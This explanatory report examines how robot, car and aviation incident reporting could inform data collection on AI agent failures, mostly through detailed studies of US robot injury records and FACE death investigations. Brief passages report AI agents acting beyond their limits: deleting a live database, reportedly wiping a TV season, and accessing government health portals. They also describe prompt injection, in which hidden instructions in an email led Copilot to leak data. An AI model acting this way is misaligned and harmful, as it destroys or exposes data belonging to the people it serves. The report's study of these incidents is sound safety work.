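# Robot, self-driving car and aviation incident reporting as models for AI agent incident data

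## What incident reports are for and how to judge them

Incident reporting means recording what went wrong with a machine, or with the people working alongside it, and passing the record to someone who can learn from it or act on it. In the United States, employers record injuries involving robots, makers and operators of automated cars report certain crashes to a federal agency, and pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential accounts of unsafe situations to NASA.

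AI agents, a newer source of failures, are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as browsers, code and accounts. A coding agent, for instance, runs commands on a company's servers, so it can do damage without anyone following its advice. When an agent deletes data or acts without permission, who would find out, and could anyone act on that information?

The public mostly learns of such events from the news, and the facts can stay in dispute. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Swedish newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent for deleting a whole season of a reality show weeks before its premiere. The broadcaster's programme director blamed human error. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) checked 253 reported agent incidents against the most detailed source its team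 could open, such as a company's own post-mortem. The team corrected 76 of the records, usually a number, a date or a model name, and found that the sources contradicted two, including the record of the Swedish deletion.

Public databases of AI failures have the same problems. They rely on media coverage, so they miss incidents that nobody publicises, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, adds that they overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The firms that run agents see more, and many monitor their own systems, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that they might not see an agent's effects further downstream. Even within a monitored service, people catch many incidents that software misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans,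 not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which a system caused harm or contributed to it | An agent deletes a customer database |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | An agent issues the delete command and a permission check blocks it |
| Trigger | The condition that makes an event reportable | A death, a hospital visit, or damage above a set sum |
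| Exposure measure | The amount of use against which one counts incidents | Miles driven, hours worked or tasks run |
| Narrative | The free-text part of a report, with an account of what happened | "The agent ran the tests, which used the live database" |
| Reporting entity | A company or person with a legal duty to report | The operator of a fleet of driverless taxis |

Fields use these terms differently, and "incident" causes the most confusion. The OECD uses it only for events that led to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's definition, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also counts near misses as incidents. In aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an "incident"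 is a case where the risk of an accident rose substantially, according to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the founding paper of the AI Incident Database. Many aviation incidents are therefore near misses in the table's terms. Anyone comparing totals from two databases first has to check how each one defines "incident".

The trigger for reporting matters just as much, because it decides what a company can lawfully keep to itself. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that other safety-critical sectors have a clear procedure for deciding what must be reported, and that their lists of reportable events include some malfunctions that harmed nobody. Exemptions can let companies avoid reporting serious incidents. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari on US state data breach laws, some of which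 exempted encrypted data. Companies in those states did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with low-priority reports, and suggest starting with a narrow set of severe events.

For cars, the reporting rules also depend on how much of the driving the machine does. The engineering society SAE ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a page on crash-reporting rules from the US road safety agency NHTSA, distinguishes two ranges on that scale. An automated driving system (ADS), at Levels 3 to 5, does the whole driving task within set conditions, and in its mature form is meant to do so without a driver's involvement. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls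 speed, but the human driver must stay attentive throughout and be ready to steer, brake or accelerate at any moment.

### Counting, detecting and explaining

People want incident reports so they can count how often a kind of failure happens, detect a hazard that nobody had listed, or explain a single event. A reporting system that serves one of these purposes well can be close to useless for another.

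Counting is the most demanding in one respect, because the number of reports mixes three quantities:

reports = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents that someone reports

Comparing companies' incident reports requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks run, and some idea of how many incidents go unreported. In a hypothetical example, company A's agents run 10 million tasks and cause 10 incidents per million, and A reports 90% of them, filing 90 reports. Company B's agents run 1 million tasks and cause 40 incidents per million, but B learns of only 30% of them and files 12 reports. On raw totals, A looks more than seven times worse. Dividing by tasks gives 9 reports per million for A and 12 for B, which ranks them correctly but hides that B's true incident rate is four times A's. NHTSA does not require companies to submit the miles their vehicles travel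 with their crash reports, and it cautions that a company with better data links to its cars may report more crashes for that reason alone.

The same problem already appears in data on AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of failures and security flaws, mostly in AI agents. Among the 336 in which a generative AI agent itself acted, real harm occurred in 8% of the records on simple assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous systems. This gap may reflect who reported the cases rather than how dangerous autonomy is. Researchers disclosing or demonstrating a flaw accounted for 76 of the 83 records on assistants, but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems, and such reports rarely involve a victim. Its authors, whose employer sells security products for agents, say their counts depend on who publishes and cannot be used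 to estimate how often agents fail.

One well-described event can be enough to detect a new hazard, even without a denominator, provided that someone reads the report and the form leaves room for something unexpected. A written narrative provides that room, whereas tick-boxes can record only the causes the form's designers thought of. Gailmard and colleagues make a similar point about the US drug regulator's reporting systems, which let the agency watch for risks without specifying them in advance.

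Near misses also help, mainly because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. These figures come from medicine, and nobody has shown that AI agents follow the same proportions.

Which incidents a reporting system detects also depends on who submits reports. Wang and colleagues sorted 199 agent incidents by how they came to light. Of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 88 involved an adversary, typically someone hiding instructions in text that the agent would read. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in ordinary use, 62 had no attacker. In those 62, the agent carried out its task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test suite that shared its database with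 the live website. A catalogue that took reports only from security researchers would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

Openness means that little can be learned from the report totals. NASA's confidential aviation reporting system has received over two million reports, but Kumar and colleagues note that, according to NASA, these reports cannot show the total frequency of an event or a stable trend.

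Explaining a single event requires detailed information about that event instead of data on many events. Ezell and colleagues look for causes in an agent's training and design, in the circumstances of the task, and in errors the agent made in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs documentation of the system and its tools, as well as the activity log, the stored record of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs. Public databases usually contain neither the documentation nor the log.

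Researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could let a malicious email make it give away confidential data. Public advisories described what happened, but did not establish whether the underlying model had failed to distinguish the email's hidden commands from the user's requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway. An engineer would presumably want to know which before trusting the repair. Collecting enough detail to answer such questions for every small failure would be expensive and would expose users' private data. Deep investigation therefore tends to cover few events and, even when excellent, provides almost no information about how often failures occur.

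### Who reports, and to whom

Incident reporting can be mandatory or voluntary. Mandates mostly cover severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, and they do produce reports. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimates that manufacturers required to report supply 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database. Voluntary systems can also cover near misses and hazards that have not yet caused an incident, and they can accept reports from people with no legal duty to report, but they suffer from under-reporting. Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring the main AI developers to report and letting everyone else do so voluntarily.

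Who receives the reports matters at least as much. A regulator can fine a company, order a repair or take a product off the market, so people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to it. Wei and Heim find that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. They add that a regulator may not be eager to collect reports that reflect badly on its own work. Both problems are smaller for an agency without enforcement powers. Pilots and air traffic controllers, for example, report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use those reports to punish them.

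Some fields have a separate body investigate serious events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. *Beyond Training* (2026) says it is essential to separate operators, regulators and investigators, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also says an investigative safety board could help find the root causes of significant AI incidents.

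The drawback of separation is that a body that only learns from incidents has to persuade someone else to act, and its files can contain a warning that the people with authority know nothing about.

### The test

An actionable signal is a report, or a pattern of reports, that reaches a body able to act, identifies what failed, and arrives early enough to matter. Four questions can be put to any reporting system:

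1. Did the report reach a body with power to act, for example to order a recall, suspend a permit or change the product?
2. Did it identify the product or practice at fault?
3. Did it arrive in time to prevent more harm of the same kind?
4. Did a documented action follow?

A report can pass the first three tests without anyone using it, so it is worth asking separately whether anyone did.

The Swedish television story does badly on this test. It reached newspaper readers, it named no product, and it remained in dispute whether an agent was involved at all. A case that Wang and colleagues mention does better. In September 2026 the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent had accessed government health portals. News of the incident reached a body with the power to act, the developer was known, and the investigation is on record. It is harder to judge whether the investigation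 came in time, which depends on how many other portals an agent could have entered in the same way.

The last question concerns only the order of events. An action that follows a report may have another cause. A regulator that opens an investigation a month after receiving a crash report may have read about the crash in the press. The manufacturer may already have been working on a repair, or a lawsuit may have prompted both to act.

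Wang and colleagues show how much more it takes to establish a cause. They treat each incident report as a causal claim and rebuild the event offline in two versions, which differ only in the hazard that the report blames. They then compare how often harm occurs:

effect of the hazard = Pr(harm, with the hazard put in) − Pr(harm, with the hazard taken out)

One reconstruction concerns a coding agent from Replit that deleted a customer's live database in 2025. When the software tests used the live database, current models wiped its records in about half the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the records survived in all 15 sessions. This is good evidence that the shared database was the cause, at least for the models tested.

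We can't observe how a year of road traffic would have gone without crash reports, but comparing jurisdictions with different reporting rules sometimes gives a rough idea of the effect of reporting. Kesari found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the encryption loophole in their breach reporting laws. This suggests that the duty to report changed how companies behaved, though states that tighten such laws may also differ in other ways.

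For most reporting systems, the best available evidence that reports led to action is a regulator's document that cites them as its reason for acting. This is much stronger evidence than the action simply coming after the reports. Readers can also wrongly conclude that reports had no effect, because a company may read its own incident reports and fix the fault without leaving a public record.

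## Robot injuries in American workplace records

American factories have used industrial robots since the early 1960s, and the first death involving one occurred at a car plant in 1979. The country still has no national register of robot injuries, so researchers search general records of workplace harm for cases that involve a robot. Each of the four main records has its own criteria for including an accident, so a single accident can appear in anywhere from none to all four.

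### Four records and their triggers

The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states compile the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which records deaths from work-related injuries. Staff collect death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files without waiting for employers to report a death. They usually look for two documents confirming that the death was work-related.

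Employers report severe injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates them. Since 2015, they have had 24 hours to report a work injury that leads to an in-patient hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye, and eight hours to report a death. The federal file of these reports leaves out states that run their own safety programmes, including Michigan, the historic centre of the car industry.

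Employers' injury logs have a much lower threshold. An employer must record a work-related injury that leads to days off, restricted duties, a job transfer, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. For each case, the employer fills in a form stating what the employee was doing, what happened and which object or substance caused the harm. An annual summary also includes the total hours worked at the site. According to OSHA's *Department of Labor releases 2023 injury, illness data* (2024), more than 375,000 establishments submitted summaries for 2023. Employers with at least 100 staff in certain high-hazard industries also had to submit the individual cases. The US Department of Labor later published more than 890,000 of these, from over 91,000 workplaces.

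A worker, or someone acting for the worker, files a workers' compensation claim to ask an insurer to pay for medical treatment or lost wages. Even a small medical bill is enough to create a record. Each state has its own rules, which makes it hard to add up claims across the country.

### Three studies, three pictures of the danger

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 of them involving stationary robots. Layne searched the death census for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. He worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research institute for workplace safety, and had access to narratives that the public cannot see. In 32 cases, the robot struck or caught the worker while moving under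 its own power. At least 24 people died while someone was maintaining the robot, often clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot-related accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015–2022, as described in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of the accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

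The largest set of cases comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the files of the state-run insurer, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers, and found 1,076 robot-related claims. Of these, 85.2% were "medical-only", meaning that the worker missed no more than seven days of work and the insurer paid for treatment but not for wages.

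| Study | Trigger | Cases found | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | Death | 41 nationwide in 26 years | 1.6 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 77 accidents in states under federal OSHA in 8 years | 9.6 |
| Suresh and colleagues | A claim for treatment or lost wages | 1,076 in Ohio in 20 years | 53.8 |

Ohio alone recorded more than five times as many claims a year as OSHA's file recorded severe accidents across many states. Even the more serious Ohio claims, for injuries that kept someone off work for at least eight days, averaged eight a year. OSHA would receive no severe injury report for a worker who missed a month with a bad back but never spent a night in hospital. Only one of the 1,076 Ohio claims was for death benefits, so a file limited to deaths would have left out nearly all of them.

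The reporting trigger also affects which injuries look typical. Finger amputations are prominent in the severe injury reports partly because an amputation is itself a reason to report. In the Ohio claims, open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses, and Suresh and colleagues put amputations in a category for diagnoses with fewer than five cases. About a fifth of the Ohio claims came from overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts for a robot, and another tenth came from falls, slips and trips.

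A safety engineer would therefore set different priorities depending on which records they used. The deaths suggest cutting the power before anyone enters a robot's work area, while Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot. The Ohio claims add lifting and floor safety, which have little to do with how a robot moves. A system that recorded only hospital admissions would miss the strains in those claims.

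In a raw count of claims, minor injuries can still obscure the serious ones. Ohio's medical-only claims cost $816 each on average and made up 9% of the total cost, while six claims for permanent total disability made up about half. Sorting the claims by cost would put those six ahead of the many claims for cuts and bruises.

None of the three totals is complete. Layne thinks his keywords probably missed some deaths. In Ohio, most very large employers insure themselves, so they are missing from the state insurer's files. Workers there may also not file claims if they fear retaliation or do not understand the system. The missing employers matter for robots in particular because large manufacturers were the first to install them.

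### The missing code for robots

All three research teams had to search free text for robots because the official codes could not be used to identify them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies each injury with the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS), which has separate codes for the type of event and the object that caused the harm. Until 2023, no object code was specific to robots. A surgical robot, for instance, shared a code with many other kinds of medical equipment, and a welding robot could be classified as metalworking machinery.

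Keyword searches are a poor substitute because they return many cases that don't involve robots. The Ohio team searched for "robot", misspellings such as "robto" and "robbot", and related terms such as "manipulator", "teach pendant" and "mechanical arm", and found 2,399 possible cases. Three people rated each case on a five-point scale from definitely robot-related to definitely not, and discussed the uncertain ones. They kept 44.9% of the cases. A search for "Robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* also returns the case of an employee who died of natural causes.

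Keyword searches also miss cases recorded in other words. The narratives for five of the 41 deaths Layne identified did not mention "robot", and he found them only through his other keywords. Searching old files for AI agents poses a similar problem, because the records may call the same kind of software a bot, an assistant or a copilot.

The weakness of this method probably explains why two official counts of robot-related deaths disagree. NIOSH (2017) announced that its researchers had identified 61 between 1992 and 2015. Layne, at the same institute, later found 41, although his search covered those years and two more. According to ISHN's *OSHA in the age of robotics*, the earlier figure also came from keyword searches of the death census. If so, Layne's list omits at least 20 of the 61 deaths.

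Layne does not discuss the earlier figure, and NIOSH's announcement gives no method. The two searches most likely used different search terms or different standards for what counts as a robot. Layne rejected, for example, cases in which the narrative mentioned robots only as part of the dead person's usual job. An earlier search with looser checks could have kept them. The drop from 61 to 41 is therefore not evidence that deaths fell. NIOSH now uses the lower number in *Robotics in the Workplace*, but the higher one had already spread through the trade press.

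States also had trouble finding robot cases. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe how Washington State's team for investigating individual deaths looked for these cases by searching the state's injury data for keywords and reading inspectors' reports. They wanted a standard classification so that they could find such cases reliably.

### What the narratives leave out

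Preventing another injury requires knowing how the robot was set up, as well as that a robot was involved. The Ohio narratives are one to three sentences long. For 54.8% of the claims, reviewers could not tell whether the robot was inside a cage, and for 32.7% they could not tell whether it had power.

Because of these gaps, the records don't show whether most of the injuries happened around uncaged robots. Reviewers classed 336 robots as uncaged and 150 as caged, and left 590 unknown. Uncaged robots make up about 70% of the known cases, but their share of all cases could be anywhere from 31%, if all the unknown robots had cages, to 86%, if none did. The remedy depends on whether the robot was caged. An injury inside a cage raises the question of how a person got in while the machine could still move, whereas an injury at an uncaged robot may mean that the employer needed a barrier or that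 the robot's sensors failed.

Suresh and colleagues put 75.7% of the Ohio claims in their "collaborative" category, but many of these workers were probably hurt by conventional robots rather than newer ones designed to work beside people. They defined the category by the robot's application, with assembly, material handling and welding among the examples. The claims also go back to 2001, more than a decade before the first safety standards for collaborative robot arms that they mention.

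Better narratives seem possible. The death census recorded the type of robot for 53% of Layne's cases from 1992–2004 and for 91% of those from 2005–2017. The Bureau greatly enlarged the space for narratives in 2011, and by then safety specialists were also paying more attention to robots. Some apparent trends come from this improvement. The share of deaths with a mention of maintenance rose from 42% to 73% between the same two periods, but Layne warns that the earlier narratives were less detailed.

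Very few of these records identify the product, so injuries caused by the same faulty gripper in ten factories look unrelated. The Bureau removes proprietary information, including brand names, from the narratives in the death census. Suresh and colleagues suggest that reports of robot injuries should include the model number, and Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed narratives in the severe injury reports.

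The severe injury reports are the best placed of these records to prompt action, because they reach OSHA within a day and OSHA can inspect the site and fine the employer. It cannot recall a robot, so a design fault in robots used by many factories falls outside its main powers. The death census goes to statisticians and the claims go to an insurer. Layne's study of robot deaths came out more than five years after the last death in it, and the Ohio study of robot injury claims more than five years after the last claim. Such findings can still inform a safety standard, but they come much too late to warn other owners of the same machine.

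### Did safety standards cut the number of claims?

Robot claims in Ohio fell 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better technology and new robot safety standards, several of which came out between 2006 and 2016, may have contributed. The head of the trade association that developed the first American robot standard had earlier told Business Insurance that robots have been safe partly because employers follow the voluntary standards.

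To test this idea, one would first want to know how many robots Ohio's insured employers were using each year. The study has no such figure. It could not even calculate injuries per employee, because reliable staff numbers were missing for some employers. The arithmetic shows how much depends on this:

change in claims per robot = (claims in 2020 ÷ claims in 2001) ÷ (robots in 2020 ÷ robots in 2001) − 1

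If the number of robots had doubled, claims per robot would have fallen by about 75%, since 0.49 ÷ 2 is roughly 0.25. If the number had halved, claims per robot would have hardly changed.

NIOSH's *Occupational Robotics Research Prioritization* (2018) cites industry data showing that American sales of industrial robots had risen since 2010 and reached a record in 2016. If Ohio followed the national pattern and workers remained as likely to file claims, the risk per robot probably fell by more than half. That would be stronger evidence of some real improvement than the raw decline is.

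Robot claims in Ohio manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but this does not show that robot standards were responsible. Recorded injuries of all kinds in American private industry also roughly halved, from 5.7 per 100 full-time workers in 2001 to 2.7 in 2020, although a 2002 change in the recording rules affects the comparison. Robot standards cannot explain the decline in occupations such as nursing and roofing. Ohio's factories also employed far fewer people in 2020 than in 2001, and many plants closed for weeks in 2020 during the pandemic.

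A shift of factory workers to temporary agencies might also have moved some claims from manufacturing to the service sector, though far too few to account for 45 missing manufacturing claims. Agency workers placed in manufacturing made 98 of the 158 service-sector claims, but service-sector claims rose only from six a year to eight.

A convincing test would compare factories that adopted a standard with similar factories that did not, or look for a drop in injuries soon after adoption. The Ohio study estimated a trend over time and had no information on who followed which standard. In 2018 NIOSH still listed the effectiveness of existing robot safety standards among the questions that needed research. The data on deaths are also inconclusive. Layne found 19 deaths in the first half of his study period and 22 in the second. If the number of robots rose, those counts are compatible with a falling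 risk per robot, but it is hard to say more from so few deaths.

### Injury rates in Amazon's warehouses

Employers' logs allow a better comparison because the annual summary includes hours worked. The usual formula gives injuries per 100 full-time workers:

injury rate = recorded injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The injury rate is the number of recorded injuries per 200,000 hours worked, the total for 100 people working 2,000 hours each in a year. A warehouse with 60 recorded injuries and 2 million hours worked has a rate of 6. Researchers who know from another source which warehouses have robots can compare rates at warehouses with and without them, even if individual reports have no robot code.

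Amazon has run many large warehouses with robots and many without, so their injury rates can be compared. The journalist Will Evans obtained internal injury records for 150 of these warehouses and reported in *How Amazon Hid Its Safety Crisis* (2020) that the rate of serious injuries in 2016–2019 was about 50% higher at the sites with robots. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran also studied injury data from Amazon's warehouses, and found in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* that severe injuries were about 40% less common at robotic sites, but less severe injuries were 77% more common. They attribute this to robots taking over much of the walking and heavy work, while the jobs left for people become faster and more repetitive.

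The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Evans counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or restricted duties, so a sore wrist that put someone on light work for a week would qualify. Under a stricter definition of "severe", the same injury would count as minor. Anyone who reported only one of the two categories could make the robots look clearly good or clearly bad.

Both comparisons are observational. Amazon chose which warehouses got robots, and those warehouses may differ from the others in age, size, products and work targets. Hours worked are also only a rough measure of exposure to robots, because they include people who never go near one. Site-wide rates can still pick up a kind of harm that the keyword studies would mostly miss. For example, a packer who strains a shoulder keeping up with a robot-fed workstation may never mention a robot, and the person filling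 in the form has no reason to.

### New codes since 2023

The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its classification in 2022 and has used the new version, OIICS 3.01, for injuries from 2023 onwards. It is not clear whether this version has a code that covers the factory robots behind most of the deaths Layne found. In its 2020 *Request for Comment* on a draft, the Bureau said that it had added codes for new technologies and gave drones and self-driving vehicles as examples, but it did not mention industrial robots. In his 2023 paper, Layne still described separate robot codes as a possibility that the Bureau was exploring.

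Even a perfect robot code would at first make new figures hard to compare with old ones. If coders could mark robots directly, the number of known robot deaths might rise simply because they had become easier to find. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already treats the 2023 revision as a break in its data series, as it explains in *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*. The revision also widened the category for injuries from contact with objects, which had covered nearly three-quarters of the robot deaths Layne identified, and the National Safety Council advises caution in comparing the new totals with earlier years in *Contact Incidents*.

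In December 2025, OSHA released the 2023 injury data reported by employers, with OIICS codes for what happened and what caused it that OSHA had assigned based on the written narratives. This was its first release with such codes, according to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025). Analysts can now group similar cases among hundreds of thousands of reports without reading each one. The data also include employers' names, so analysts can link a cluster of injuries to a particular site and, through the annual summaries, to the hours worked there. The National Law Review expects OSHA to use the case details to choose where to inspect.

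For robots, the gain depends on which codes are available and what the employer wrote. If a type of machine has its own code, an analyst could count injuries involving it across the large employers that send in case details, including many that insure themselves and so are missing from the Ohio claims. If a robot shares a code with ordinary machinery, the analyst has to search the narratives for keywords. If the employer wrote only that a machine hit a worker's hand, neither method can establish that the machine was a robot.

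## Investigating single robot deaths

NIOSH has investigated individual deaths at work since 1982 through its Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) programme, which collects the details that injury records leave out. Some state health and labour departments have run their own federally funded FACE investigations since 1989.

### How a FACE investigation works

FACE teams visit the sites of only a small selection of workplace deaths. NIOSH chooses priority categories using the national death census and other evidence, and states can add their own. NIOSH's *Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) Program* lists five current priorities: robots, tree care, forklifts and warehousing, tow trucks, and waste collection. Teams can learn of a death by chance. *The Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation program's role* (Higgins, Casini and colleagues, 2001) describes one case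 Iowa's team heard about from a resident who had been listening to the radio, and another New Jersey's team found in a newspaper.

The investigators are safety professionals, engineers or industrial hygienists (specialists in workplace health hazards). They examine the site, interview managers and witnesses, and read the reports of the police, the medical examiner and OSHA. Their method comes from the injury researcher William Haddon, who held that most injuries have several causes and are preventable. They collect facts about the source of the harmful energy, the victim and the workplace before, during and after the event. For a robot death, the facts from before might include a gap in a fence, and those from after might include how long it took to free the victim.

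The finished report contains an account of the death, the factors that contributed to it, and recommendations for preventing another. It does not name the employer, the victim or the witnesses. The team gives it to the employer, and NIOSH posts it online.

FACE investigators leave fines and other enforcement to OSHA and its state counterparts, and do not assign blame. They depend on employers to let them in. In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) say they stressed to one company that their visit was for research, after state officials had already done their own investigation. They say they could not have done the work without the company's voluntary cooperation.

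### A die-cast operator's death in 1984

That company made metal parts in Michigan and had automated two of its 24 die-casting machines. In July 1984 a robot there fatally injured a 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience. The county coroner reported the death to a federal scheme for deaths involving products, which passed the report to NIOSH. About a month after the accident, an epidemiologist, a safety engineer and a mechanical engineer spent two days at the plant.

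According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot took each casting out of the machine, dipped it in a cooling tank and placed it in a press, in a 27-step cycle that lasted about a minute. A safety rail ran along two sides of its work area. The rail had an interlocked gate that would stop the robot when opened, but there was a 32-inch gap at one end of the rail and a 19-inch gap at the other. The operator either climbed past the rail or walked through a gap while the robot was running. He had an air gun with him, so his co-workers thought he had gone in to clear scrap metal off the floor.

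The back of the robot pinned the operator against a steel pole meant to restrain the arm if the robot went out of control. The robot stalled when it hit him but kept pressing on his chest. A man at the next machine, who could not see him, heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Co-workers tried and failed to free him with the robot's hand-held controller. The director of manufacturing finally freed him with a controller from another robot. The operator died five days later.

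NIOSH's report suggests that the major factor may have been the operator's behaviour. Three weeks earlier he had finished a training course that warned against entering the area, and co-workers had warned him too, so it is doubtful that more training or another warning would have saved him. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) gives more weight to the equipment. The rail was probably less effective against deliberate entry than accidental entry, and nobody at the plant seems to have recognised the danger of the pole. People watch a robot's arm and may assume that the space behind it is safe.

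Sanderson and colleagues therefore recommended enclosing robots completely with fences and interlocked gates, painting the robot's full range of movement on the floor, and no longer using safety poles. They also recommended training and strict supervision. The company had already replaced its rail with a chain-link fence. NIOSH's original report said the fence made unauthorised entry impossible, but Sanderson and colleagues wrote only that it made entry harder, and noted that employees sometimes climb fences.

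Unauthorised entry looked like a fairly small problem in the injury counts of the time. CDC cites surveys in which it accounted for 11.2% of non-fatal robot injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden, while the largest share of injuries happened during programming or repair. Sanderson and colleagues compared the Michigan death with four in Japan and saw the same pattern in all five. Experienced workers had bypassed a safety measure to go in and fix something, and the robot had struck them from behind and crushed them against other equipment. Five cases cannot establish how common this pattern is, but unlike the percentages, they give an engineer something specific to change, such as the position of a pole.

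NIOSH believed this was the first documented robot death in the United States, but a robot had killed a Ford worker, Robert Williams, in the same state five years earlier. In January 1979, Williams entered a storage area where a one-ton robot retrieved parts. Judge Sullivan, of the Michigan Court of Appeals, wrote that Williams was investigating a malfunction, but according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, he was fetching a part from a storage bin, and the robot was considered too slow. The robot's arm hit him in the head and killed him. His family sued, arguing that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million. FACE did not exist in 1979, and NIOSH's researchers evidently did not learn of the death from the lawsuit.

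### The same cause in 2001 and 2015

In January 2001 a robot killed a worker at a Michigan plastics factory. The robot moved along a frame above a moulding machine and lifted out finished parts. *Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot*, a report by Michigan's FACE team (MIFACE), describes how the man looked through a closed gate into the machine, possibly for tools he had borrowed. Opening the gate would have stopped the robot, but he instead climbed onto another part of the machine, about 15 feet up, and put his head in the robot's path.

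The employer had told staff to keep away from that side of the machine, but had not guarded the robot's path or recognised it as a hazard. The moulding machine itself had several safety devices. The company had added the robot six to eight months earlier, without a risk assessment.

The third death involved a driverless forklift at a water-bottling plant in Washington State in December 2015. The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) explains that the vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm whenever its sensors detected an obstacle. Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, caught on the forks and set off the alarm. The manufacturer's manual required workers to press the emergency stop before clearing an obstacle, because the vehicle would otherwise restart as soon as the obstacle was gone.

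Investigators believe that a 45-year-old warehouse coordinator reached under the raised forks to remove a strip of plastic without first pressing the emergency stop. He was probably outside the area the sensors covered. Once the plastic was out of the way, the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle.

In all three FACE cases, someone entered the danger area of a machine that still had power, apparently to deal with a small problem. Only the forklift was standing still, so it may have looked safe. NIOSH's 1984 report had asked trainers to emphasise this danger: "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped". Schoonover and colleagues describe a nonfatal injury from the same hazard. A worker bumped the remote control of a demolition robot that was not in emergency-stop mode, and the robot moved and pinned him against a wall.

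The Washington team recommended that employers include the manufacturer's safety requirements in their written procedures, train workers on the hazards, and do spot checks. According to the slideshow version of *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, the company trained its staff to press the emergency stop first and to remove plastic with a long-handled snipping tool. The tool is the better precaution because it keeps people out from under the forks even when they forget to press the emergency stop.

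The report does not recommend that the manufacturer change the automatic restart. A vehicle that stayed still until someone pressed a reset button outside the danger area would have protected a worker who had never read the manual. The report also does not name the manufacturer, so other warehouses could not tell from it whether they owned the same model.

### From investigations to safety standards

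NIOSH published a national warning, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), within five months of the 1984 death. It recommends interlocked barriers and backup sensors that stop the robot when anyone crosses the barrier. It also recommends barriers around fixed posts, and instruments that let people diagnose faults from outside the robot's range. If someone has to work within that range, it says a colleague should stand by to turn the robot off. NIOSH asked managers, robot designers, safety inspectors and trade journal editors to adopt the advice and pass it on.

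This alert describes the death, so its link to the investigation is clear. Its link to official guidance is also clear, because OSHA's *Robotics* still lists the alert among its references for recognising hazards.

It is much less clear whether the death influenced R15.06, the American safety standard for industrial robots. The robot industry's trade association, now called the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), develops this standard. Sanderson and colleagues cite a confidential 1984 draft of an American robot standard to support their advice on fences, so work on a standard was probably under way before NIOSH had any findings. The documented influence is therefore that of the draft standard on the investigation.

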